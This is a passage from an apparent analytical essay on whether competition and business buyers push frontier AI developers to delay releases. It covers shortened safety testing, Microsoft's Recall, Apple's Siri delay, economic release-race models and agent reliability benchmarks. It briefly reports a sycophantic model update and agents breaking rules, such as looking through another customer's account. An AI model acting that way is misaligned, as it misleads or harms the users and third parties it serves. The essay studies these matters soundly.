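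The Financial Times found the same trend in April 2025. Some staff and outside testers told the paper that they now had only days to assess OpenAI's new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, which is plausible for tests made up of thousands of standard questions but less so for finding faults that take a person two months to discover.

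Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, the document that reports a model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. Google had called the March version experimental and said that it had tested the model. The delay doesn't mean that the tests were late, but until the card appeared, buyers had to rely on Google's statement that it had done them.

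OpenAI then made its rivals' conduct part of its own safety rules. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how it tests for and guards against severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the version of 15 April 2025, a model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

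The new version has a clause for the case in which another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it meets these conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed that the rival really did so;
- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
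- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to prove it.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm if criminals can already get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, while legitimate customers still face refusals and delays. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to "avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The company does not appear to have publicly invoked the clause in 2025.

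Critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, still singled out OpenAI's clause (Fortune, 2025). Even with its conditions, the clause could let one careless company lower safeguards across the industry to just above its own level. Suppose that four developers have safeguards worth 10 on some scale, and a fifth releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 2. If the four all have OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the fifth. Each would have to judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but it would be making that judgment about its own model, with sales at stake.

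Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, its internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models in judging whether a release has enough safeguards. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. The company also said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements. So it was fitting its tests to the pace of its releases, whereas the restraint hypothesis predicts that it would delay releases until testing was finished.

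Competition also led OpenAI to delay some products. In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, the Wall Street Journal and The Information reported. He postponed work on advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December but said the model had been in preparation for months, so the memo may not have sped up its release much.

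Altman wanted better reliability and postponed several products to get it. But he was worried about losing users to Google, and the products he postponed mattered less for competing with it. Competition can make a product more reliable without delaying its release.

### Recall and Siri

Microsoft introduced Recall on 20 May 2024 as the main feature of its new line of Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes frequent screenshots so that users can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to release it as a preview with the computers on 18 June.

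Security researchers found the flaw in Microsoft's Recall before the feature reached ordinary customers, so it had harmed nobody. Several released code that could extract the pictures and text Recall stored, and Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found a way to automate the theft, according to The Record's *Microsoft shelves Recall feature release after security uproar* (2024). Senator Ron Wyden compared the feature to spyware. Tech Monitor reported that Britain's privacy regulator said it was asking Microsoft about its safeguards.

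Microsoft first tried to fix Recall without delaying its launch. On 7 June it said that the feature would be off unless the user turned it on, and that it would encrypt the records more thoroughly. Six days later it removed Recall from the launch altogether, according to its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). That same day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised Congress to put security ahead of fast product development, according to Axios' *Microsoft slows Recall release to test security* (2024). He was there because foreign hackers had exploited earlier security failures at Microsoft, so a new scandal would have been unusually damaging that week.

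Microsoft gave volunteer testers a preview of Recall in November 2024, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall finally launches for Copilot+ PCs* (2025), and made it generally available on 25 April 2025. Axios' *Microsoft makes delayed AI Recall feature available* (2025) reported that the company conceded it might have lost some momentum because of the delay. Microsoft had spent the previous year advertising its new computers' speed and battery life instead of their AI.

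The danger with Recall was that a thief could read its record of the screen, which is a matter of safety rather than reliability in the strict sense. As far as anyone reported, Recall recorded the screen as Microsoft intended. The new version of Siri is a clearer case of unreliability, because it failed too often.

In June 2024 Apple announced an upgrade that would let Siri find answers in a user's messages and email and take actions inside other apps. In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025), Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said he had expected to deliver it by December or, failing that, by spring. On 7 March 2025 Apple said it needed longer and expected to release the features "in the coming year", according to Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025).

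Robby Walker, the executive in charge of Siri, gave his staff a more exact reason at an internal meeting. He said the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger. Walker added that "our competitors might have launched them in this state or worse". He was consoling a disappointed team and had an incentive to attribute the delay to high standards. Still, his comparison of Apple's choice with what its rivals might have done is rare and useful evidence of restraint.

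Federighi said the first design for the new Siri could never reach the quality customers expected, so Apple had to move to a second one. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, said his team tore the assistant down and rebuilt it, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (2026). International Business Times' *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul* reported that the new Siri arrived in September 2026 as an optional, English-only test version.

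Apple had still raced to announce the features. Federighi said it did so early partly because the world wanted to know what Apple thought about AI. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reports that customers then bought phones because of abilities that did not exist, and that Apple took down an advertisement showing one of them. The delay protected users from a faulty assistant, but it did not help customers who had already bought a phone for these features.

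### Why these two products waited

The table places each case on the five-step scale, which runs from repair after release to slower development. "None" means the company took no step on the scale.

| Case | Who bore the harm | What the company did | How long it took | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, February 2023 | Alphabet's shareholders | Opened it to the public about when planned | No visible delay | None |
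| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Users | Limited the length of chats | Loosened within days | Restricted access, after release |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Offended users; Google's reputation | Stopped it from drawing people | About 6 months | Restricted access, after release |
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Nobody identified | Shortened testing, by press reports | No delay | None |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Users given bad advice | Adjusted the system while it ran | About 2 weeks | Repair after release |
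| Recall, June 2024 | Nobody, before release | Removed it from the launch and redesigned its security | About 10 months | Delayed release |
| Siri, March 2025 | Buyers promised the features | Rebuilt it | About 18 months | Delayed release |
| OpenAI's testing, spring 2025 | Nobody identified | Shortened testing, by press reports | No delay | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Nobody identified | Published its test results late | Results came 3 weeks after release | None |
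| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users, especially vulnerable ones | Restored the old version | About 4 days | Repair after release |
| Grok, July 2025 | Third parties and users | Deleted posts and changed the code | Days | Repair after release |
| "Code red", December 2025 | Nobody identified | Postponed side products to improve ChatGPT | Not announced | Delayed release, but because of a rival |

Bing Chat and Gemini's image generator count as restricted access because users temporarily lost a feature, but both had launched on schedule.

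Microsoft and Apple both knew about the faults before they released the products. Microsoft had shown Recall publicly four weeks before its planned release, which gave researchers time to attack it, and Apple's own staff had measured Siri's failures. But knowing about a fault early isn't enough to delay a launch, since OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though its testers had sensed that something was wrong.

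Delay also cost both companies little. The new PCs went on sale without Recall, and Apple kept selling iPhones with the old Siri. A company whose main business is selling access to its models loses much more when it holds back a new one. Economists have formally modelled how a company should weigh those lost sales against the cost of a failure. A low cost of delay isn't enough to make a company wait either, though. Google could have kept running its search engine without AI Overviews, but it evidently feared that people would take their questions to chatbots instead.

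The last difference is how easily the company could undo the damage. OpenAI restored its old model in about a day, because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Microsoft could not have recovered a customer's passwords once a thief had copied them. Siri was meant to act on private messages and inside other apps, where a wrong action might be hard to reverse. Companies may therefore take more care with agents, which take actions, than they did with chatbots that mostly produced text. Two cases are too few to say which of these differences mattered most.

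The pressure on Microsoft also came mainly from researchers, politicians and a regulator rather than from buyers who threatened to leave. Apple anticipated its customers' disappointment, so its delay fits the restraint hypothesis better. Yet neither delay slowed the frontier developers. Apple built the new Siri with Google, using Google's Gemini technology, so the most demanding customer in this list gave a frontier developer more business.

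### Delays that nobody announced

Most of these cases are famous because they went wrong in public, so the table leaves out products that companies quietly held back. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it then, and the public learned of this only later. Anthropic said it wanted more safety testing and did not want to start a race. It did not cite customers' demands as the reason. Other companies may have made similar decisions without disclosing them.

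Before the pauses of 2026, frontier developers also announced some shorter delays, which lasted weeks. In June 2024 OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone could download, saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests. OpenAI released it on 5 August. As with Recall, the company cannot take back a downloadable model after releasing it.

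A quick repair may be a sign that customers care about reliability. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days because users complained, and it probably would have acted more slowly otherwise. But such demand gives developers more reason to repair quickly than to test for longer, unless they expect some of the damage to be permanent or some customers to leave for good.

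## What do economic models predict when failures cost money but being first pays?

Most economic models of AI competition predict that companies will release too early if being first wins them a lasting share of the market and someone else pays for much of the damage when a product fails. A company that expects to pay enough for its own failures will wait. The amount needed depends largely on the size of the first-mover advantage, so a cost that restrains companies in one market may not restrain them in another.

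### A simple release game

This example is the author's own and uses invented numbers. Two companies have each finished a new model, and each can release it now or test it first. There is a 20% chance that both models share a serious flaw, which testing would reveal. If the models are safe, the market is worth 100. The companies get 50 each if they release at the same time; otherwise, the first to release gets 70 and the second gets 30. A company that releases a flawed model without testing it loses H, which includes refunds, cancelled contracts and any other costs of the failure. A company that tests and finds the flaw releases nothing, and its payoff is zero.

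If both companies test, each has an 80% chance of earning 50, so its expected sales are 40. If one of them releases now instead, it has an 80% chance of earning 70, which is worth 56, and a 20% chance of losing H. Early release therefore adds 16 to its expected sales and 0.2 × H to its expected losses, so it pays whenever H is below 80. The threshold is the same if the rival releases early, because stopping to test then lowers a company's expected sales from 40 to 24, also a difference of 16.

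The table shows what one company can expect to earn when H is 50.

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests first | 40 | 24 |
| Company releases now | 46 | 30 |

Releasing now is better in both columns, so both companies do it and earn 30 each. They would earn 40 each if both tested, but a company that tests while its rival releases earns only 24.

So far H covers only the losses that buyers pass back to the company. Suppose that each flawed release also does 200 of harm to third parties. If both companies release early, third parties face a 20% chance of losing 400, an expected loss of 80. Racing also costs the two companies 20 between them. But with H at 50, each will still release early unless it must also bear more than 30 of the 200 in harm to third parties, or 15%.

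A smaller first-mover advantage can also make both companies wait. If an early release wins 60% of the market instead of 70%, it adds only 8 to expected sales, and the threshold for H falls from 80 to 40. Buyers' losses of 50 are then enough, even if third parties never recover anything.

The threshold is V × (s − ½) × (1 − p) / p, where V is the value of the market, s is the early company's share and p is the chance of a serious flaw. Companies therefore have less reason to test as their models become more reliable. If p falls from 20% to 5% and nothing else changes, the threshold rises from 80 to 380. The head start is then almost certain to pay off, so the risk of a flaw restrains a company only if the flaw would be very expensive.

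### Imperfect tests and shared flaws

Real tests miss some unsafe products, and companies learn from each other's failures. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes both in a two-period game. Each company can release its product in the first period or wait for the second. A company that waits can run a test, which never flags a safe product as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one. Releasing the product reveals for certain whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws it, so the damage lasts one period. If it is safe and the rival arrives later, the early company keeps more than half of the market.

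Choi and colleagues begin by showing that even a monopolist may have little use for testing. If it cares equally about both periods and the test catches less than half of unsafe products, it ignores the test and either releases immediately or never releases. By waiting, it would lose a period of sales and still be unsure whether the product was safe.

The monopolist's choice matches what is best for society when L = D / (1 + C), where D is the total harm from an unsafe product, L is the part the company pays, and C is what consumers gain for every 1 of the company's profit. Full liability would make the company too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm but collect only some of the benefits. If consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, the company should pay a quarter of the harm.

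Competition can produce a race to the bottom, which Choi and colleagues define as both companies releasing in the first period even though they would earn more in total if neither did. To illustrate their formulas with the numbers from the earlier example, suppose a safe product earns a lone seller 100 in each period, an early company keeps 70% of the market, and there is a 20% chance that the products share a flaw. The test catches every flaw. A flaw costs a lone seller 500, while two sellers lose 250 each because each has half the customers.

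If both companies wait, each can expect a payoff of 40. A company that releases alone can expect 36, so it has no reason to move first. But if its rival releases, it can expect 24 from waiting and 30 from releasing too. Each company therefore does best by doing what the other does. Choi and colleagues call the worse outcome, in which both release, a race driven by fear of missing out. It happens partly because a company that releases alongside a rival has fewer customers to compensate if the product fails.

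In this version of the game the cost of a flaw to a lone seller determines the outcome as follows:

- below 400, the companies earn most in total by releasing early, so there is no conflict between them;
- from 400 to 480, they would earn more in total by waiting, but each releases whatever its rival does;
- from 480 to 560, they may both wait or both release, depending on what each expects of the other;
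- above 560, each waits whatever its rival does.

Google became less cautious after ChatGPT appeared. This looks a little like the third case, though Google may simply have learned from ChatGPT that the public wanted chatbots.

Setting liability at the right level does not necessarily end the race. Suppose a flaw does 1,800 of harm and consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit. Under the formula, a lone seller then pays a quarter of the harm, or 450. Society and both companies would be better off if both companies waited, but both release because 450 is below 480. Choi and colleagues conclude that governments may also need to regulate releases directly or shrink the first-mover advantage, for example by supporting models that anyone can download.

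When tests are good, companies with similar technology are more likely to race. Models trained in much the same way tend to have the same flaws, so if one company's product is safe, its rival's probably is too. A company that releases early can then expect to face a rival later, which makes a head start more valuable.

But shared flaws can also make companies wait so long that they reduce their own profits. If the products have identical flaws, a company can let its rival release first and learn at no cost whether its own product is safe. Suppose the test catches only three-quarters of flaws and a flaw costs a lone seller 650. Each company would earn 15 if both released together and about 12 if both waited. A company that releases alone earns 6, while its waiting rival earns 24. So neither releases in the first period, and both earn less than if they had released together.

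Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only by the standard of the companies' profits. When an unsafe product would do enormous harm to others and the two periods matter equally, society is better off if nobody releases early, so the companies' reluctance to go first is useful restraint, even though each company is waiting for another to take the risk.

Whether competition leads to a race to the bottom or to insufficient entry depends on the chance of a flaw and the size of the head start. Choi and colleagues work out the general case, assuming that a flaw costs a company no more than one period's profit. At a 60% chance of a flaw, a race to the bottom can occur if the early company keeps more than 75% of the market, and insufficient entry can occur if it keeps less. Races driven by fear of missing out can occur under a wider range of conditions. Above a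 73% chance of a flaw, no company releases early, with or without competition. These chances are very high for a commercial product because the assumed cost of failure is low. A company with so little to lose has no reason to wait for a test unless its product is more likely than not to be unsafe.

### Where a first-mover advantage comes from

Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early AI company might keep its lead. Users' questions and corrections help it improve the model, and a better model attracts more users. Customers who build an agent into their daily work would have to set up and adjust a replacement if they switched. Developers also use their best models to build the next ones, which encourages them to race to develop models more than to release them.

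Choi and colleagues acknowledge that other economists doubt the advantage from users' data is large, because rivals may have similar data and a model may soon learn little from additional data. Contracts also do not lock in many of Anthropic's customers, though switching could still be difficult.

Demand for reliability could increase the first-mover advantage. In the model, an early company is still selling in the second period only if its product has proved safe in use, while a newcomer's product has only passed a test. Choi and colleagues note that the early company's larger share can therefore represent a premium for proven safety. A cautious bank might reward the company that released first by choosing an AI model that other banks have used for a year over one that its developer spent that year testing.

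The size of the advantage from being first can make a large difference to release dates. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) treats time as continuous and lets an AI model improve for as long as its developer delays its release. Buyers pay more for a better model, so even a monopolist that pays for none of the harm to society has a reason to wait, though a developer with a rival has much less reason to do so.

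In Qi's model, demand for quality delays release, but the first-mover advantage removes most of that delay. Under Qi's formulas, with an illustrative 10% yearly discount rate and an AI model that closes about 63% of its remaining gap to perfection each year, a monopolist would wait about 29 months. Two competitors would release after about 9 months if the first to release gets 60% of the market, and after about 5 months if it gets 70%. The paper is a preliminary draft that has not been peer-reviewed, so these dates show only how the argument works.

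### Cheap repairs

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) explains why cheap repairs encourage early releases of ordinary software. A software company writes a patch once and can send it to ten customers or ten million for almost the same cost, while a carmaker has to repair each faulty car separately. A larger market therefore gives a software company more reason to release a buggier product sooner and fix it later.

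The release game shows how this can increase total harm. Suppose that without patches a flawed release would cost a company 100 and third parties 400. Since 100 is above the threshold of 80, both companies test first and nobody is hurt. Then the companies learn to patch quickly, which halves the harm from each failure. A flawed release now costs a company 50, which is below the threshold, and third parties 200. Both companies release early, and third parties' expected loss rises from zero to 80.

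Quick repair weakens a company's incentive to look for flaws that testing could find before release. It is still valuable when the company would have released early anyway, and it is the only remedy for flaws that no test would have found.

Choi and colleagues don't model patches, but they let a company withdraw an unsafe product after one period, which has a similar effect. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of a flaw, no useful test exists, and a monopolist would earn 100 a period from it. If the monopolist could never withdraw the product, it would release it only if failure cost less than 400 a period. If it could withdraw the product after one bad period, it would accept a failure cost of up to 800, because it would bear that cost for only one period but earn profits for two if the product were safe.

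A patch lowers H only for the part of the loss that it prevents, so it does little about irreversible failures such as stolen passwords. Patches should therefore save less money for a developer whose agents can move money or delete records than for a developer of chatbots.

### Buyers who pay for safer models

Competition has a more encouraging effect in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026). In this paper, a single developer sells access to its model to several competing businesses, and the businesses bear the losses from accidents. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the developer's.

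The developer chooses how many examples to collect for the model's safety training. It then bargains with each business separately over the price. Each business can add its own examples before it competes for customers. More examples make accidents rarer, though each one helps less than the last.

A business adds this many examples:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here n is the developer's number of examples (plus one, to allow for the model's basic safety), and k_m is the total amount of safety training the business finds worth paying for. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 and reflects how well the developer's general examples suit the business's particular work. Suppose k_m is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If n is 2,500, the developer's examples are worth 50 of the business's own, so the business adds another 50. If n is 10,000, they are worth 100, so the business adds none.

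The businesses want more safety when accidents cost them more, when extra training prevents accidents more effectively, or when training examples are cheaper. In one simple case, where doubling the training halves the avoidable accident costs, quadrupling those costs doubles k_m, the amount of training the businesses want. The pressure for safety therefore grows with the cost of failure, but less than proportionally.

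Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from winning those customers, but the industry doesn't, because they have only moved from one agency to another. However, tougher competition also reduces the businesses' profits, and so reduces the amount they can usefully spend on safety.

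The developer doesn't pay for accidents directly, but it gains from a safer model because businesses will pay more for it. However, it has to share that gain with them. Suppose an improvement is worth 10 to each business, and the developer gets half of that through bargaining. The developer will make the improvement only if the cost is below 5 per business, although the industry as a whole would benefit at any cost below 10. The businesses would be better off if they jointly paid the developer to do more, but each one negotiates alone.

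If the developer gets half of the gain and ρ is 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects only a quarter of the examples that would be best for industry profit. This applies when the fee is a flat sum on top of the cost of running the model and the businesses still add some training themselves. Their finished products are then no less safe, because the businesses make up the difference at greater expense. A customer that cannot train a model could not do this, but Tsoy does not include such customers.

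Charging per token raises the cost of everything a business sells, which hurts the business more than it helps the developer. The developer therefore gets less out of the bargain than it would with a flat fee, and invests less in safety. Anthropic sells mostly by the token, so its pricing may be worse for safety than a flat fee.

Tsoy's main model has only one developer. In an appendix, Tsoy considers several and argues that competition would lower their prices without changing how much they spend on safety, provided that businesses find it hard to switch developers. But the model has no release date, so it leaves out the gain from releasing early, which causes the race in the other models.

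In Tsoy's model, a law that moved part of the existing liability from the businesses to the developer would not change spending on safety, because the developer would raise its price to cover the liability. Liability beyond what the businesses already bear would increase spending on safety if training could prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it could reduce that spending by making the whole trade less profitable.

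Tsoy models smaller errors that become rarer with more training, and expressly excludes catastrophes. Buyers in the model also bear the harm from every accident that affects the outcome. These assumptions are reasonable for errors like bad travel advice, but they poorly fit an agent that serves its buyer well while damaging somebody else's computers. More spending on safety also counts as restraint only if it delays something. A developer with enough money could hire more people to collect examples and still release on the same day.

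### Races to develop

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study a race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, money that a company spends on speed is not available for safety. As more companies join, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda teach.

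In some economic models, companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good on average. If others are racing anyway, a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part. Slowing down would not protect it, so the prospect of enormous harm does not deter it from trying to win.

The same problem can arise on a smaller scale if one developer's failure brings a backlash against all of them, as Anthropic fears. Suppose that in the release game a company loses 100 from its own flawed release and 40 from the backlash to a rival's. If the rival tests, the company tests too, because that avoids the full loss of 100. If the rival releases, testing saves the company only 60, because it would lose the other 40 anyway. Since 60 is below the threshold of 80, the company also releases. A loss of 100 would be enough to make both companies test if there were no shared blame,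 but with it each company tests only if it trusts the other to do the same.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition. In the model, three developers divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. In an illustrative calculation, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they all followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, this would take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

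These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose to go that fast. Given those inputs, removing the contest for commercial leadership eliminates over 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk. The rest comes from each developer ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. If Gan removes the contest second, it accounts for less, and its average share across the two orders is 65%. With a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed, that average is 44%.

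Gan deliberately leaves sales to customers out of what developers try to maximise, so customers cannot restrain developers in this model. This simplification would be wrong for a company that needs this year's revenue to pay for next year's computing power, but it may be roughly right for a developer that believes the winner of the race will earn far more than any current customer pays.

Gan and Bueno de Mesquita's group differ on whether one careful developer can slow the others. In the Bueno de Mesquita group's model, when one company convincingly commits to safer, slower work, its competitors slow down too. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly, that even this depends on how the market rewards the winner, and that a common rule for all developers is much more effective. If Gan is right, a developer that slows down to satisfy its own buyers would do little to slow the whole race.

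### Why the predictions differ

The models give different answers mainly because companies in them compete over different things and face different costs.

| Model | What companies choose | Who bears the cost of failure | What being first brings | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | When to release | The company in part, society the rest | A larger market share | Earlier release, or later if companies wait to learn from a rival |
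| Qi | When to release | Society | A larger market share | Earlier release |
| Tsoy | How much to spend on safety | Business buyers | Nothing | Businesses generally spend more on safety than is best for industry profit |
| Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Everyone | The prize of AGI | More speed and less safety |
| Gan | How much computing power to use for research | All developers | Better odds of commercial leadership | Faster development |

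Tsoy's result is the most favourable to the restraint hypothesis, but it depends on buyers noticing accidents and bearing their cost. If third parties bore the cost instead, the businesses would have no reason to pay extra for a safer AI model, and the developer would have no reason to provide one. The result also concerns competition among buyers, so it doesn't imply that competition among developers would improve safety.

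A related disagreement is about whether buyers see a safer product as worse or better. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, represent this with a number, θ. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on those odds, and if θ is negative, better performance improves them. They suggest that θ may be low or negative when buyers count only safe systems as good ones. For example, few people would buy a fast self-driving car that often crashed.

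Jensen and colleagues point out that a maker of self-driving cars faces a choice between safety and usefulness. It can let the car drive itself only on motorways, or also on city streets, where self-driving is more useful but more dangerous. Developers of AI agents have a similar choice. An agent that can only draft a payment is safer than one that can send it, but a busy customer may well pay more for the second.

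Buyers can influence a release date by raising the cost of a failure or by changing the reward for being early, and the reward may matter more. In the release game, if buyers valued testing so much that an untested early product won no more than half the market, both companies would test even if a failure cost them very little. If buyers prefer whatever comes out first, or trust it because others have already used it, a developer will wait only if doing so avoids a large loss. The models cannot show which kind of buyer is more common, or how much of the harm to outsiders developers must legally pay for.

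## Do business buyers reward the more reliable developer?

Business buyers reward developers whose models handle their everyday work well, and reliability is part of that. But there is little sign that their demands have made any frontier developer slow down. Buyers cannot see rare failures before they pay, and they gain little from protecting third parties. Engineering teams also do most of the spending, and programmers can often catch an AI tool's mistakes themselves.

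### What a buyer can measure

Suppose an airline wants an agent to handle refunds, and it tests the agent on each request k times. It can count the requests that the agent gets right at least once, which researchers call pass@k, or those it gets right every time, which they call pass^k. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, explains that a large gap between the two means the agent can do the work but not dependably. The airline should care more about pass^k, because it needs the right answer for every customer.

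If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every request, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.1⁸). It has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times (0.9⁸). To have a 90% chance of succeeding all eight times, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of individual attempts.

Another agent might also average 90% by always handling the same 90% of requests correctly and always failing on the rest. Its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%. The airline can give the difficult requests to its staff and trust the agent with everything else, which it can't do with an agent that fails at random. Rabanser and colleagues argue similarly for measuring consistency separately from accuracy.

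The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made software tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were.

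The newer models were substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. They were not much more consistent, though, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many failed when someone rephrased the request.

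Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of the work that companies do. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected their calculation of outcome consistency after readers spotted a mistake in an earlier version. But later tests on other kinds of work found similar problems. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on more than fixing reported bugs, many models scored between a third and a half as high when they had to succeed in all three attempts instead of one.

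*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) covers newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and sorts its analytical tasks into "go", "divert" and "stop". Eleven of the 13 agents did not complete a single "divert" task with every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of them. The failures recurred across attempts, so a buyer could not have fixed them by running the agent twice. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent on the "stop" tasks, and either succeeded in all three attempts at a task or failed in all three.

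Buyers also can't reward the more reliable developer unless one is clearly more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues found that the three developers' models scored similarly, and they describe the plateau as industry-wide. A company that drops one supplier because its agent is inconsistent will probably get another inconsistent agent. Claude models were better at estimating their own chances of success, for example, but a customer might never notice such differences in ordinary use.

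### Failures that a trial won't reveal

Rare failures are much harder to measure than common ones. Suppose one agent deletes a database once in 10,000 runs. A rival developer spends three more months on testing, and its agent does so once in 100,000 runs. A buyer tries each agent 300 times. The worse agent has a 97% chance of finishing the trial without deleting a database, and the better one has a 99.7% chance. Both will probably look perfect, so the buyer has no reason to pay more for the extra testing.

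A buyer may also overlook harm that an agent does to other people. Rabanser and colleagues examined the full record of each τ-bench run, because an agent can break a rule and still reach the right result. An airline that checks only whether the customer got the correct refund would not notice if the agent had looked through another customer's account to work it out.

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) why good products can disappear when buyers can't recognise them. In his example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is bad (a lemon) but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale drops and the price falls further.

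This could happen with AI. Suppose a carefully tested model costs 85 to supply and is worth 100 to a buyer, while a hastily tested one costs 50 and is worth 60. Buyers can't tell them apart and think half the models on sale are carefully tested, so they'll pay 80 for either. A developer that tests carefully would lose 5 on each sale, so it cuts its testing. Buyers soon realise that only hastily tested models are left and pay 60. Nobody sells the carefully tested model, even though it would have produced a total gain of 15 for buyer and developer, compared with 10 for the hastily tested one.

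The used-car comparison is imperfect. A business pays for AI every month and learns within weeks whether an agent gets dates wrong, so the lemons problem should be mild for everyday errors. It is more serious for rare, expensive failures, but even there the developer may not know how dangerous its own model is, whereas the owner of a bad car usually knows the car is bad.

Even with better information, buyers would have little financial reason to pay for a safer agent when the harm falls on outsiders and the buyers bear none of the cost.

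Akerlof suggested that guarantees, brand names and licences could help buyers recognise quality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes something like a licence. Testers would set the minimum acceptable results, then run each agent repeatedly. They would report each result separately instead of combining them into one score, and record how often the agent attempted something forbidden and how often another system blocked it.

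A bank could use such a profile to compare agents before signing a contract. If enough banks required the same minimum, a developer might hold back an agent that failed to meet it. However, the tests would need a very large number of runs to detect a failure that happens once in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers may improve their scores without fixing the faults, and that a company could use a good score to justify deploying an agent too soon.

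### Why businesses choose one model over another

When Anthropic surveyed more than 80,000 people around the world, unreliability was their most common concern about AI, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Some customers seem to act on this concern. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Anthropic's model was more secure than its competitors'. He adds that independent safety benchmarks support that impression. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told him that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask.

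Jensen sells Claude, and Salesforce is Anthropic's partner, so both have an interest in this explanation. Kahn concludes that Claude wins business customers largely because it performs better at their tasks, particularly coding. The design company Figma had built many of its AI features with OpenAI's models, but it chose Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps because Anthropic's models were consistently good at generating code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some of its office software after finding that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better.

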